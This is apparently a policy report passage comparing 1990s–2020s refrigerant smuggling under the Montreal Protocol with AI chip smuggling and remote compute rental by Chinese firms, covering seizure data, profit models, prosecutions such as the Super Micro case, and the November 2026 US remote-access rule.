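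Governments that dealt with the problem either abolished the exempt category, as the Dutch did with imports of used CFCs, or made the exempt product look different. Both would be harder with AI chips, because most governments would want to keep an exemption for hospitals, and an exempt H100 bought by a hospital is the same product as one that counts toward the cap.

The other weakness was that customs officers usually compared one document with another instead of opening containers. Opening every container declared as CFCs would have caught very little, because the smuggled gas was declared as something else. It would have been easy, at least in small countries. Brack and colleagues estimate that the world's CFC imports in 2004 would have filled about 2,500 containers, and almost 50 countries received less than one container each. To find the smuggled gas, officers would also have had to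 open shipments of HCFCs, which filled about 15,000 containers that year, and then HFCs and other chemicals.

Vanuatu imports so little that its officials check every shipment of refrigerant or equipment that might contain a controlled gas. Elsewhere, testing can cost more than the case seems worth. When Fiji prosecuted a man and a company over a single container of CFC-12, it spent $14,000 to send a sample abroad for analysis and fly in an expert witness, and the court fined the two defendants a total of $1,200.

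Some checks cost almost nothing, though. Customs officers in Karachi received a tip that a tank labelled as HFC-32 held 18 tonnes of HCFC-22. One of them had taken a course on the Protocol and knew that each gas has its own pressure at a given temperature. The tank's gauge readings matched HCFC-22 rather than HFC-32, and a test confirmed that the gas was HCFC-22.

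## How large the illegal trade was and what reduced it

Every figure for the total illegal trade is an estimate, because smugglers don't report their shipments. Seizure records are more reliable, but they cover only the gas that officers found. A government needs to know the size of the whole trade to judge whether its quota is working, but it usually has only seizure records.

### Estimates from the CFC years

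EIA reports that American officials estimated smugglers brought 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 into the United States in 1994 and 1995. A car air conditioner holds roughly a kilogram, so that was enough to refill 7.5 to 15 million of the 130 million cars whose air conditioners still used it.

For Europe, EIA cites industry analysts who put the black market at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. The Dehon Group's estimate was lower, and its method is known. The company worked out total sales from its own third of the market, subtracted everything that could legally have supplied them, and assumed that smugglers had supplied the rest. Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* prints the results:

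| Tonnes of CFCs in Europe | 1992 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 34,800 | 14,000 | 9,500 |
| Legal production | 34,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Stocks | 0 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Recycling | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Remainder | 0 | 8,000 | 6,500 |

On these figures, smugglers supplied 57 per cent of European sales in 1995 and 68 per cent in 1996. But the smuggling figure is what remains after the other lines are subtracted, so any mistake in them changes it. If Dehon really had 40 per cent of the market instead of a third, total sales in 1995 were about 11,700 tonnes and smuggling was about 5,700. Dehon may also have missed some stocks. Austria's CFC imports doubled to 1,518 tonnes in 1994, and most of them never appeared in the environment ministry's register. Traders were apparently storing the gas to sell in other member states once Austria joined the EU in January 1995. With both corrections,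 smuggling in 1995 would still be more than 4,000 tonnes.

Prices also suggested that illegal CFCs were reaching the market. The refrigeration industry had expected CFC prices to rise quickly after the EU's production ban, but The Independent reported in 1995 that they had stayed flat or risen slowly. Legal stocks could explain some of this, but only for a short time. Even so, an EU group studying the illegal trade disbanded in 1996 for lack of evidence, a year before investigators broke up the Taifun ring.

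Estimates for the whole world vary more. Clark and Newman give about 20,000 tonnes a year for the mid-1990s, or over 12 per cent of world production. The European FluoroCarbons Technical Committee (EFCTC), which represents refrigerant manufacturers, gives up to 38,000 tonnes, or 20 per cent of legal trade, in *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*. EIA's *Tracing suspicious shipments of ozone-depleting Substances*, a set of slides from 2012, gives 40,000 tonnes for the late 1990s, so EIA has published both the lowest and highest of these figures. If the American estimate is a two-year total, adding it to the analysts' figure for Europe gives about 14,000 to 27,500 tonnes a year. Developing countries could still buy CFCs legally then, so they had little reason to smuggle them, and the lower world figure seems more likely.

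After developing countries froze their consumption in 1999, much of the illegal trade moved there. The 880 tonnes smuggled into India equalled about 12 per cent of the country's annual use. UNEP estimated that smugglers took up to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs into developing countries in 2006. The Philippine Star (2008) describes a UNEP study that compared export and import records across Asia and the Pacific and found more than half of the trade unaccounted for. Like Dehon's, this method overstates smuggling when clerks forget to record legal imports.

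### What customs officers caught

Governments have been able to report cases of illegal trade to the Ozone Secretariat since 2002, but they are not required to. The Secretariat's *Compilation of information provided by parties on illegal trade in controlled substances* (2026) lists 1,107 cases up to 27 April 2026, totalling about 3,700 tonnes. That is less than half of what Dehon thought smugglers sold in Europe in 1995 alone.

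Eleven Parties reported more than 80 per cent of the cases. Comparing the latest list with the one in the Ozone Secretariat's *Compilation of information provided by parties on illegal trade practices* (2024) shows how much depends on who bothers to report:

| Party | Cases by April 2024 | Cases by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 233 | 239 |
| United States | 78 | 166 |
| Poland | 42 | 164 |
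| Lithuania | 116 | 137 |
| France | 16 | 66 |
| Italy | 34 | 62 |
| China | 16 | 16 |

The reported figures depend on how much countries report as well as how much is smuggled. Polish smuggling surely didn't quadruple in two years. China, where most of the gas originates, has reported only one more case than the Seychelles, which has about 120,000 people. India and the United Arab Emirates have reported none, although much of India's illegal gas came through Dubai. The reported total rose from 1,781 tonnes in early 2023 to about 3,000 a year later, after the Parties had asked one another for more reports and the Secretariat had improved its reporting form.

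EIA keeps its own count of seizures from public sources such as press reports. For 2002 to 2023 it recorded 638 seizures in 73 countries, weighing 5,866 tonnes, while the Secretariat recorded 559 cases weighing 1,781 tonnes. The case counts are similar, but EIA's total weight is more than three times as high. One innocent reason is that the Parties had asked for fully proved cases, which leaves out seizures still before the courts. Some reports also omit the weight. EIA's list is incomplete too, because it depends on customs services announcing what they find.

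Suppose smugglers bring 1,000 tonnes a year into each of two countries. The first checks one shipment in ten and seizes 100 tonnes, while the second checks one in a hundred and seizes 10. Seizure figures would make smuggling look ten times as large in the first country. If smuggling into the first country then fell by half while officers doubled their checks, they would still seize 100 tonnes, and the figures would show no improvement.

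Seizures also overrepresent whatever is easiest to spot. According to EPA (2021), close to 90 per cent of some 500 HFC cases reported for 2018 to 2020 involved disposable cylinders, which the EU had banned and which an officer can recognise on sight. Gas in an ordinary refillable cylinder with plausible papers is much less likely to appear in the database.

### HFCs in the European Union

The EU has limited HFC sales since 2015 and has the largest recent black market for which figures exist. EIA dates the first reports of gas sold outside the quota to 2016. The illegal trade surged around the price peak of 2018, and prices have stayed high. EIA's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) shows that distributors were paying more than ten times the 2014 price by early 2025.

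Most of the legal price of the refrigerant R-404A now pays for quota. In mid-2025, quota cost about €16 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. A kilogram of R-404A counts as 3.9 tonnes, so a legal importer paid about €62 in quota for each kilogram, which repair companies bought for around €80. Sellers in Italy offered it to EIA's undercover investigators for an average of €38 per kilogram, less than the cost of the quota alone. The average price on Facebook in Poland was about €20.

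Most of the smuggled gas came from China. Some reached Poland through Russia and Ukraine, and some reached Bulgaria through Turkey and Albania. When Poland and Bulgaria tightened their checks, Romania became an important entry point. Once inside the EU, the gas crossed no more customs borders, and EU law requires proof of quota only when the gas first enters the market. A representative of one Italian importer told EIA that his company sold 6,000 to 7,000 cylinders a year on a quota for about 3,200, and that the authorities could not control this. The company denies breaking any rules.

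How much came in is a matter of dispute:

| Year | Illegal HFCs, million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Share of that year's quota | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | over 5% | Honeywell, a producer |
| 2018 | up to 16.3 | over 16% | EIA |
| 2018 | up to 34 | 33% | EFCTC |
| 2019 | up to 31 | about 30% | EFCTC |

EIA's *Doors Wide Open* (2019) gives Honeywell's figure and EIA's own, which EIA derived from customs data. EFCTC's *Illegal Refrigerant Imports Could Be As Much As One Third* (2020) gives the producers' figures for 2018, and Cooling Post's *Illegal refrigerant market hit 31MtCO2e in 2019* gives those for 2019.

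The producers' figure of 34 million tonnes seems to have two parts. Cooling Post's *Illegal imports a third of the European F-gas quota* reports that Oxera, a consultancy working for the producers, found a mismatch of about 19 million tonnes in the trade data. EFCTC's *The Biggest Black Market You've Never Heard Of* (2020) adds 15 million tonnes of Chinese exports to the EU's neighbours. These exports had risen steeply as the EU quota tightened, and EFCTC judged that normal growth in those countries could not explain the increase. It is reasonable to suspect smuggling, but the estimate counts every unexplained tonne as smuggled into the EU, and some may have stayed in Turkey or Ukraine.

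None of the parties to this dispute is neutral. EFCTC's members make the refrigerants that smuggled gas undercuts, and in 2022 the industry put its lost profits at up to €640 million a year. EIA campaigns for stricter rules. The European Commission, which had earlier called the illegal market "insignificant", runs the quota system and would look bad if large amounts of gas were evading it. The best independent evidence is a 2019 survey of car repair shops by the government of the German state of Hessen, which found that about 25 per cent of their HFC-134a was illegal. The survey covered one gas in one region, but its result fits the higher estimates better than the Commission's view. In 2021 EIA raised its own estimate to 20 to 30 per cent of legal trade. TRT World reports that when EIA returned to the subject in 2024, it gave no new estimate but thought very little had changed.

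European officers seized 918 tonnes of HFCs between 2018 and 2020, equivalent to 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That was about 5 per cent of the illegal gas if EIA's 2018 figure held for all three years, and less than 3 per cent by the producers' figures.

Seizures have since grown, from about 250 tonnes in 2023 to 670 in 2024, and EFCTC (2026) expects more than 900 tonnes this year. If the mix of gases has not changed, the 2024 seizures were equivalent to about 1.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That would be 6 per cent of the illegal trade if it had stayed at 30 million tonnes, or 15 to 22 per cent if it had shrunk along with the legal quota, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

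In February 2024 the EU adopted a tougher regulation. Each member state must now set its maximum fine at no less than five times the market value of the gas, or eight times for a second offence within five years. A company that exceeds its quota loses twice the excess from its next allocation. Customs computers are also supposed to check an importer's remaining quota as the gas arrives, but by February 2026 Belgium was perhaps the only country to have connected its system.

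The regulation also bans servicing refrigeration equipment with new gas of the strongest kinds, such as R-404A, but lets repairers use reclaimed gas until 2030. EIA says fewer traders now sell R-404A openly. Some of its investigators' contacts were selling new gas as reclaimed, as smugglers did with CFCs in the 1990s. The next test will come in 2027, when the quota drops from about 43 million tonnes to about 22 million and prices will probably rise again.

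The United States began requiring allowances for HFCs in January 2022 and had already set up a task force to police them. US agencies stopped 889,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent at the border in fiscal year 2022, according to *Importers Penalized for HFC Violations*, a note from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In the task force's first year, EPA also cancelled more than five million tonnes of allowances held by companies it suspected of breaking the licensing and reporting rules. Cancelling allowances doesn't require port inspections, but it only works on companies that hold allowances. These figures don't show how much HFC entered the country undetected.

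### What shrank the CFC trade

By 2001, Clark and Newman saw signs that smuggling into the United States and the EU had declined. They credited prosecutions in the United States and a ban on sale and use in the EU.

The United States formed a task force in 1995 that combined the FBI, customs, the EPA and the Department of Justice. EIA reports that between 1998 and mid-2003, 119 defendants pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. Courts imposed 76 years in prison, $40 million in fines and $30 million in restitution, and officers seized 900 tonnes of CFCs. The Department of Justice had counted 114 convictions nationwide by March 2002, with $67 million in fines and restitution. The two totals are so close that EIA's probably includes cases from before 1998.

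The average sentence was under eight months, but the leaders got much longer terms. In 1995 the first person to go to prison for CFC smuggling under the Clean Air Act received 22 months and a $6,000 fine. According to EPA, the head of a larger conspiracy got six and a half years in January 2003 and had to pay $1.8 million in restitution. Defendants in another case gave up a $2 million mansion, a diamond ring and two BMWs.

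Prosecutors also went after buyers. In 2010 a court ordered Mar-Cone Appliance Parts to pay more than $1 million for buying and reselling 101 tonnes of smuggled HCFC-22, worth about $850,000. The risk of losing more than the gas is worth gives distributors a good reason to ask where it came from.

Europe had far fewer prosecutions and relied more on changing the law. As long as anyone could sell CFCs from old stock, an inspector who found a cylinder in a warehouse had to prove that it had arrived illegally. Once the EU banned the sale and use of CFCs and halons, with a few exceptions, the cylinder itself was evidence. The ban didn't end the trade at once. Danish refrigeration companies were still finding smuggled CFC-12 from Lithuania, Poland and Russia.

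Falling demand probably mattered as much as either the arrests or the ban. Dehon's figures show European sales falling from 34,800 tonnes in 1992 to 9,500 in 1996. The smuggled tonnage fell by 1,500 tonnes between 1995 and 1996, before the first big arrests and several years before the ban. Demand was also falling in the United States, regardless of the task force's work, because cars that needed CFC-12 were wearing out every year. Supply shrank later, when China agreed to close its CFC factories by 2007, three years earlier than the treaty required, in return for money from the Multilateral Fund.

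All of this happened within about a decade, so it is impossible to say how much each measure contributed. Some of the illegal trade also moved rather than stopped, since the trade into developing countries grew as the trade into rich ones shrank.

### What a smuggler can expect to earn

In 2020 a representative of Koura, an HFC producer, estimated that one illegal shipment into the EU could earn €200,000, while the fine could be as low as €5,000. Koura had an interest in making the problem sound bad, but the Secretariat's cases include similarly low fines. One importer paid a $40,000 fine for 22,900 kilograms of HCFC-22, or $1.75 a kilogram. The HCFC-22 in an American case was worth about $9 a kilogram, based on the value in ACHR News' *HCFC-22 Smugglers Sentenced to 30 Months* (2010).

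A smuggler's expected profit depends on the chance of getting caught (p), the profit if the shipment gets through, and the losses if it doesn't:

expected profit = (1 − p) × profit − p × (cost of the gas + fine)

Suppose the gas cost €100,000 and would sell for €300,000, which gives Koura's profit of €200,000. The table compares the €5,000 fine with the maximum fines that the 2024 regulation requires countries to allow, for a first and a second offence:

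| Chance of getting caught | €5,000 fine | Five times the value (€1.5 million) | Eight times the value (€2.4 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €184,750 | €110,000 | €65,000 |
| 10% | €169,500 | €20,000 | −€70,000 |
| 25% | €123,750 | −€250,000 | −€475,000 |
| 50% | €47,500 | −€700,000 | −€1,150,000 |
| Smuggling stops paying above | 66% | 11% | 7% |

With a €5,000 fine, officers would have to catch two shipments in three to make smuggling unprofitable. With the new maximum fines, they would have to catch about one in nine. But if they catch only 3 to 5 per cent of the gas, as estimated from the 2018 to 2020 figures, smuggling is still profitable on average, even if every court imposes the maximum.

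Actual penalties are usually milder. Governments reported a fine in only about 265 of the Secretariat's 1,107 cases and criminal charges in about 63. In roughly 215 cases they refused entry or sent the goods back. A smuggler who gets his gas back loses only the freight cost and can try another port. If freight costs €10,000, smuggling stays profitable until officers stop 95 per cent of shipments. The 2024 regulation's ban on re-exporting illegal gas may do more good than the larger fines.

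A company can also avoid a large fine by going bankrupt. Prison is harder to avoid, which may be why American prosecutors seem to have had more effect than European inspectors. In the HCFC-22 case, the company and James Garrido had to pay a $40,000 fine and forfeit $1.3 million, about a third of what the gas was worth. Garrido was also sentenced to 30 months in prison.

The other approach is to make smuggling less profitable by cutting demand, which lowers the price of smuggled gas for every seller, including those officers never catch. EIA calculates that a supermarket that switches to refrigeration without HFCs recovers the cost through lower energy bills in four to ten years, and the equipment lasts about 15 years. But by 2024 only 30 per cent of the EU's large central refrigeration systems had switched, so the other 70 per cent still needed the gas while the quota shrank.

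### The same sum for chips

Chips are much easier to carry than refrigerant of the same value. In 2026 Greek police arrested five people suspected of bringing HFCs from Albania and seized 234 cylinders worth about $96,000, according to Refindustry's *EIA reports refrigerant smuggling cases ahead of Montreal Protocol meeting* (2026). At 2025 prices, the same amount would buy three H100s, which fit in a rucksack.

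On the other hand, losing a shipment would hurt a chip smuggler more. Suppose he buys 16 H100s for $500,000 and can resell them for $750,000. Even without a fine, he would lose money on average once officers seized more than a third of his shipments, compared with two-thirds for the refrigerant. Fines of five times the resale value would lower the chip smuggler's threshold to about 6 per cent. A strict cap would raise the mark-up on chips, and therefore both of his thresholds.

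The MIRI draft's registration rule would work something like the EU's ban on selling and using CFCs, because an inspector who found an undeclared cluster would not need to prove how the chips got there. Demand would be harder to reduce, because without a substitute, AI companies would keep wanting chips for as long as the cap lasted and would pay more for them if it were tightened.

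## How computing power leaks through intermediaries

Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and they cannot get one for the best chips. Chinese companies have still obtained large numbers of these chips, some by buying them from smugglers and others by renting them in another country, which was generally legal until November 2026. China never agreed to the American controls, so they differ from the Montreal Protocol's caps, but they have shown how a country can get chips that another government is trying to withhold.

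### The American prosecutions

The best evidence on smuggling comes from American criminal cases, although much of it is untested. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five prosecutions with 14 defendants. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, and the court excluded key evidence in one case.

In most of the schemes that prosecutors describe, a company that looks like an ordinary customer orders servers and gives a permitted country as the destination. The servers go to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and someone there sends them on to China. These are some of the main cases, with chip counts from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026):

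| Case | Alleged intermediaries | Alleged size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | A property company, then Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s | Four men arrested, November 2025 |
| Houston | Hao Global, with false shipping papers | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Thai buyers | Companies in Thailand | 750 servers ordered for $170 million | Three people charged |
| Super Micro | An unnamed company in Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million of them sent to China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
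| EarthMade | Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million of servers | Owner arrested, October 2026 |

In the Tampa case, the buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. Fortune (2025) reports that the chips allegedly travelled from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand, and that, according to the indictment, China's military wanted them to design and test weapons.

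In the Houston case, the Department of Justice alleged that Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers from China and misdescribed the goods on its shipping papers. Workers at an American warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist. Epoch AI's figure of 1,776 H100s comes from the plea deal, so it is one of the few quantities supported by more than an accusation.

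The case with the Thai buyers shows why the sums in these cases should not be added up. According to the Department of Justice, one of the three defendants ordered the 750 servers from a Californian manufacturer in October 2023, and 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence. But ordering them does not mean they were delivered, and Epoch AI's list of diverted chips leaves the case out.

The most recent big arrest, on 1 October 2026, was of Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced a three-count indictment against him. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of American technology to the Chinese government. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that his company, EarthMade, allegedly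 sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 with false documents about who would use them. In one transaction he allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $280,000 each. The case has not gone to trial.

The indictment also states that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies don't normally pay for the goods they carry, so EarthMade's bank may have had a better chance of noticing a problem than any customs officer. In another Los Angeles-area prosecution, customs officers had little reason to be suspicious. EconoTimes reports that the papers for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore looked valid when the goods left because, according to prosecutors, neither destination needed a licence at the time.

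### Counting 2,107 servers

Super Micro Computer is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Wally Liaw; the former general manager of its Taiwan office, Steven Chang; and a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* lists the charges as conspiring to break the export-control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the government. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five.

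Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to Gizmodo, at least $510 million worth went to China in unmarked boxes between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI notes that, according to the indictment, Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers. Anyone who compared its orders with its floor space could have seen this, just as Indian dealers could have seen that Nepal was importing far more CFCs than it used.

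Super Micro's compliance team checked the equipment in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the inspectors were looking at non-working dummies. According to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. AI servers usually hold eight chips each, so the team may have signed off on about 17,000 chips that were somewhere else.

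The Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. The indictment describes a recording from the evening before, in which Sun and others loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to other machines. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

On 12 November 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him to. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang is at large. Sun's plea does not establish Liaw's guilt, and the Department of Justice says readers should treat every fact in the indictment as an allegation. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips had entered China.

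Refrigerant smugglers hid illegal cylinders behind legal ones in a container. A chip smuggler who expects an inspection instead has to make it look as if chips that have gone are still there. Dummies and stickers can pass a count, but an inspector who switched on a few of the machines would presumably have discovered the fakes.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's position

The largest suspected diversion after Super Micro's involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing power, and has led to no charges. According to investigative reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff catalogued about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some of those may be in storage or another data centre, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility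 that none went to China.

The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, said that Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American officials and Singapore's police inspected the company together in June 2025. Commerce later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November.

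Nvidia long played down the problem. In December 2025 it still called reports of smuggling schemes like the one in the Super Micro indictment "far-fetched", although it had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list six months earlier. Its position changed in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The board then set up a committee on national security and export controls, and the company said it would appoint a new compliance officer.

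Fifteen national security and AI policy specialists have asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after it had evidence of diversion, or "deliberately blinded itself". ChinaTechNews' *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) quotes the letter and an unnamed source who said that Nvidia was not the target of any existing national security investigation. Nvidia makes money on a chip whoever ends up with it, but it could lose export licences worth far more than the smuggled sales in a scandal.

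### How many chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the first well-known estimate of chip smuggling into China. CNAS (2025) put the 2024 total at 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would supply about 10 per cent of China's capacity for training models and 6 per cent of its capacity for running them.

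CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI uses nearly the same ranges and assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips a year. Some evidence supports the number of sellers, because reporters from the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal found between 70 and 100 of them. The volume per seller is much more of a guess, with the top of its range nearly 60 times the bottom.

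In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It measured this in H100-equivalents, which adjust for newer chips being faster, and combined two methods. One uses sellers in China, as CNAS did. The other starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations are false or overstated and some diverted chips never reached China, then raises it for undetected smuggling.

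A simplified version shows how much depends on the last step. Suppose half the alleged chips, 141,000, really got to China:

| Share of smuggling that came to light | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,410,000 |
| 25% | 564,000 |
| 80% | 176,000 |

Epoch AI's own model gives a median of 530,000 for this half, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The middle detection rate of 25 per cent draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those crimes are a reasonable comparison because catching one repeat offender also exposes earlier deals, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

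Combining the two halves, Epoch AI estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000. The two estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its model from CNAS.

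Epoch AI says the 300,000 or so chips allegedly smuggled equal a quarter of China's legal imports and domestic production over the same period, which implies that those came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. On the median estimate of 660,000, smugglers therefore supplied about a third of the computing power inside China, and on the highest estimate more than half. But 660,000 is only about 3 per cent of the global stock, and Epoch AI doubts that smuggling can close the gap between Chinese companies and the big American cloud providers.

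Customs records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At roughly $31,000 a chip, the average in Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Researchers used the same method on CFC shipments from China to Indonesia. Clerical errors can distort both comparisons, and not every server contains AI chips. In the CFC case, the exporting country had recorded more than the importing one. With the servers, the importing country recorded more, and China's customs officers had no reason to leave them out because importing them breaks American law rather than Chinese law.

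Smuggling also responds to the rules. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for the H20, which cut off a chip China had already spent nearly $18 billion on. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months. In 2026 American companies can sell H200s to China legally if the government approves and takes a 25 per cent cut. This ought to reduce demand for smuggled chips, but Epoch AI is unsure whether it has.

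### Chips and refrigerants

AI chip smuggling resembles the CFC smuggling of the 1990s. In both cases, smugglers profit from a price difference across a border. Epoch AI puts black-market prices in China at about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, though in one reported deal $180 million of chips sold for $230 million, a mark-up of 28 per cent. The companies that buy the chips often have little business of their own, like some of the newcomers who collected EU refrigerant quotas. The chips go through Singapore and its neighbours, as thousands of tonnes of CFCs once did, partly because a few extra containers don't stand out among so much legal trade.

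Chips are worth far more for their weight than smuggled CFCs. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so at Lui's price of $280,000 it is worth over $2,000 a kilogram, while Taifun charged $35 a kilogram for smuggled CFC-12. A chip smuggler can therefore afford warehouses, lawyers and rows of dummy servers.

For an inspector, the most useful difference between chips and refrigerant is that somebody knows where each chip started. Nvidia designs most of the chips and its servers have serial numbers, so its staff could tell that they had seen 86,000 of Megaspeed's chips and not the rest. Refrigerant has no serial number, and its manufacturer can't recognise it once it's in another cylinder. The Super Micro case shows that stickers aren't enough, which is one reason for the interest in location verification, where the chip itself helps confirm where it is.

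But the country receiving the chips may want them. The American and Italian governments wanted to stop the CFC-12 arriving in Miami and Salerno, and the treaty required them to try. Selling export-controlled chips is not a crime in China, and dealers advertise them in shops and online. According to the FBI, the customer in the Lui case was the Chinese government. If China joined a treaty with a national cap, it would have a legal duty to police these sales. But its officials would be stopping imports that some of them had wanted, so other countries would reasonably ask for more proof than customs figures.

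China does not welcome every chip, however. According to Epoch AI, it restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again in July 2025. In Singapore, a transit country, officials had no legal power to inspect CFCs in transit during the CFC years, but police there have helped inspect Megaspeed.

### Renting instead of buying

Renting computing power is cheaper than smuggling chips. Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully buys 10,000 H100s and installs them in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. A Chinese AI developer can rent them by the hour, send its code and training data over the network, and download the finished model. Customs checks cannot detect this because no chip enters China.

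Until November 2026, American law allowed most of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau did limit some remote access. For example, its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires Chinese buyers of H200s to screen the people who use those chips over a network.

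Congress tried to go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A revised version has since passed the House, despite opposition from industry groups and foreign governments that dislike giving Washington such wide power over an international service. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill, arguing that existing law does not clearly cover rented chips, but says the Senate's text defines cloud services too narrowly.

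By August 2026, an American agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly leased chips in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere in the region.

Estimates of the total computing power available to China are poor. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and finds that most of it is either Chinese-made or rented abroad. Subtracting the 1.2 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for legal imports and domestic production, and the 660,000 smuggled, leaves nearly a million for rentals. This is only a rough guess, because the two groups may count domestic chips differently. If it's about right, Chinese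 companies were getting more computing power from legal rentals than from smuggling.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, regulates the chips rather than the rental contract directly. A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to certain customers. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

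Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the licensing threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. At the speed the MIRI draft treaty assumes, 760 H100s would take about 15 days to do 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit for any training run, and over four years to do 10^26. So Chinese developers can still train small models on rented chips without anyone needing a licence, but not models close to the largest.

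Data centres that share work over a network count as one. This makes it harder to split a big training run among several providers, because their sites would have to be linked. Running a finished model needs no such link, so small rentals from unconnected providers could still add up to a lot of computing power for serving customers.

The rule also applies to data centres that bought their chips lawfully and later found a large Chinese customer. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Online shops and social media companies can keep renting chips to recommend products and posts.

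A separate part of the rule requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau says the risk of diversion is higher than normal. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia without this licence, while its Singaporean competitor must apply for one. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Bureau never enforced.

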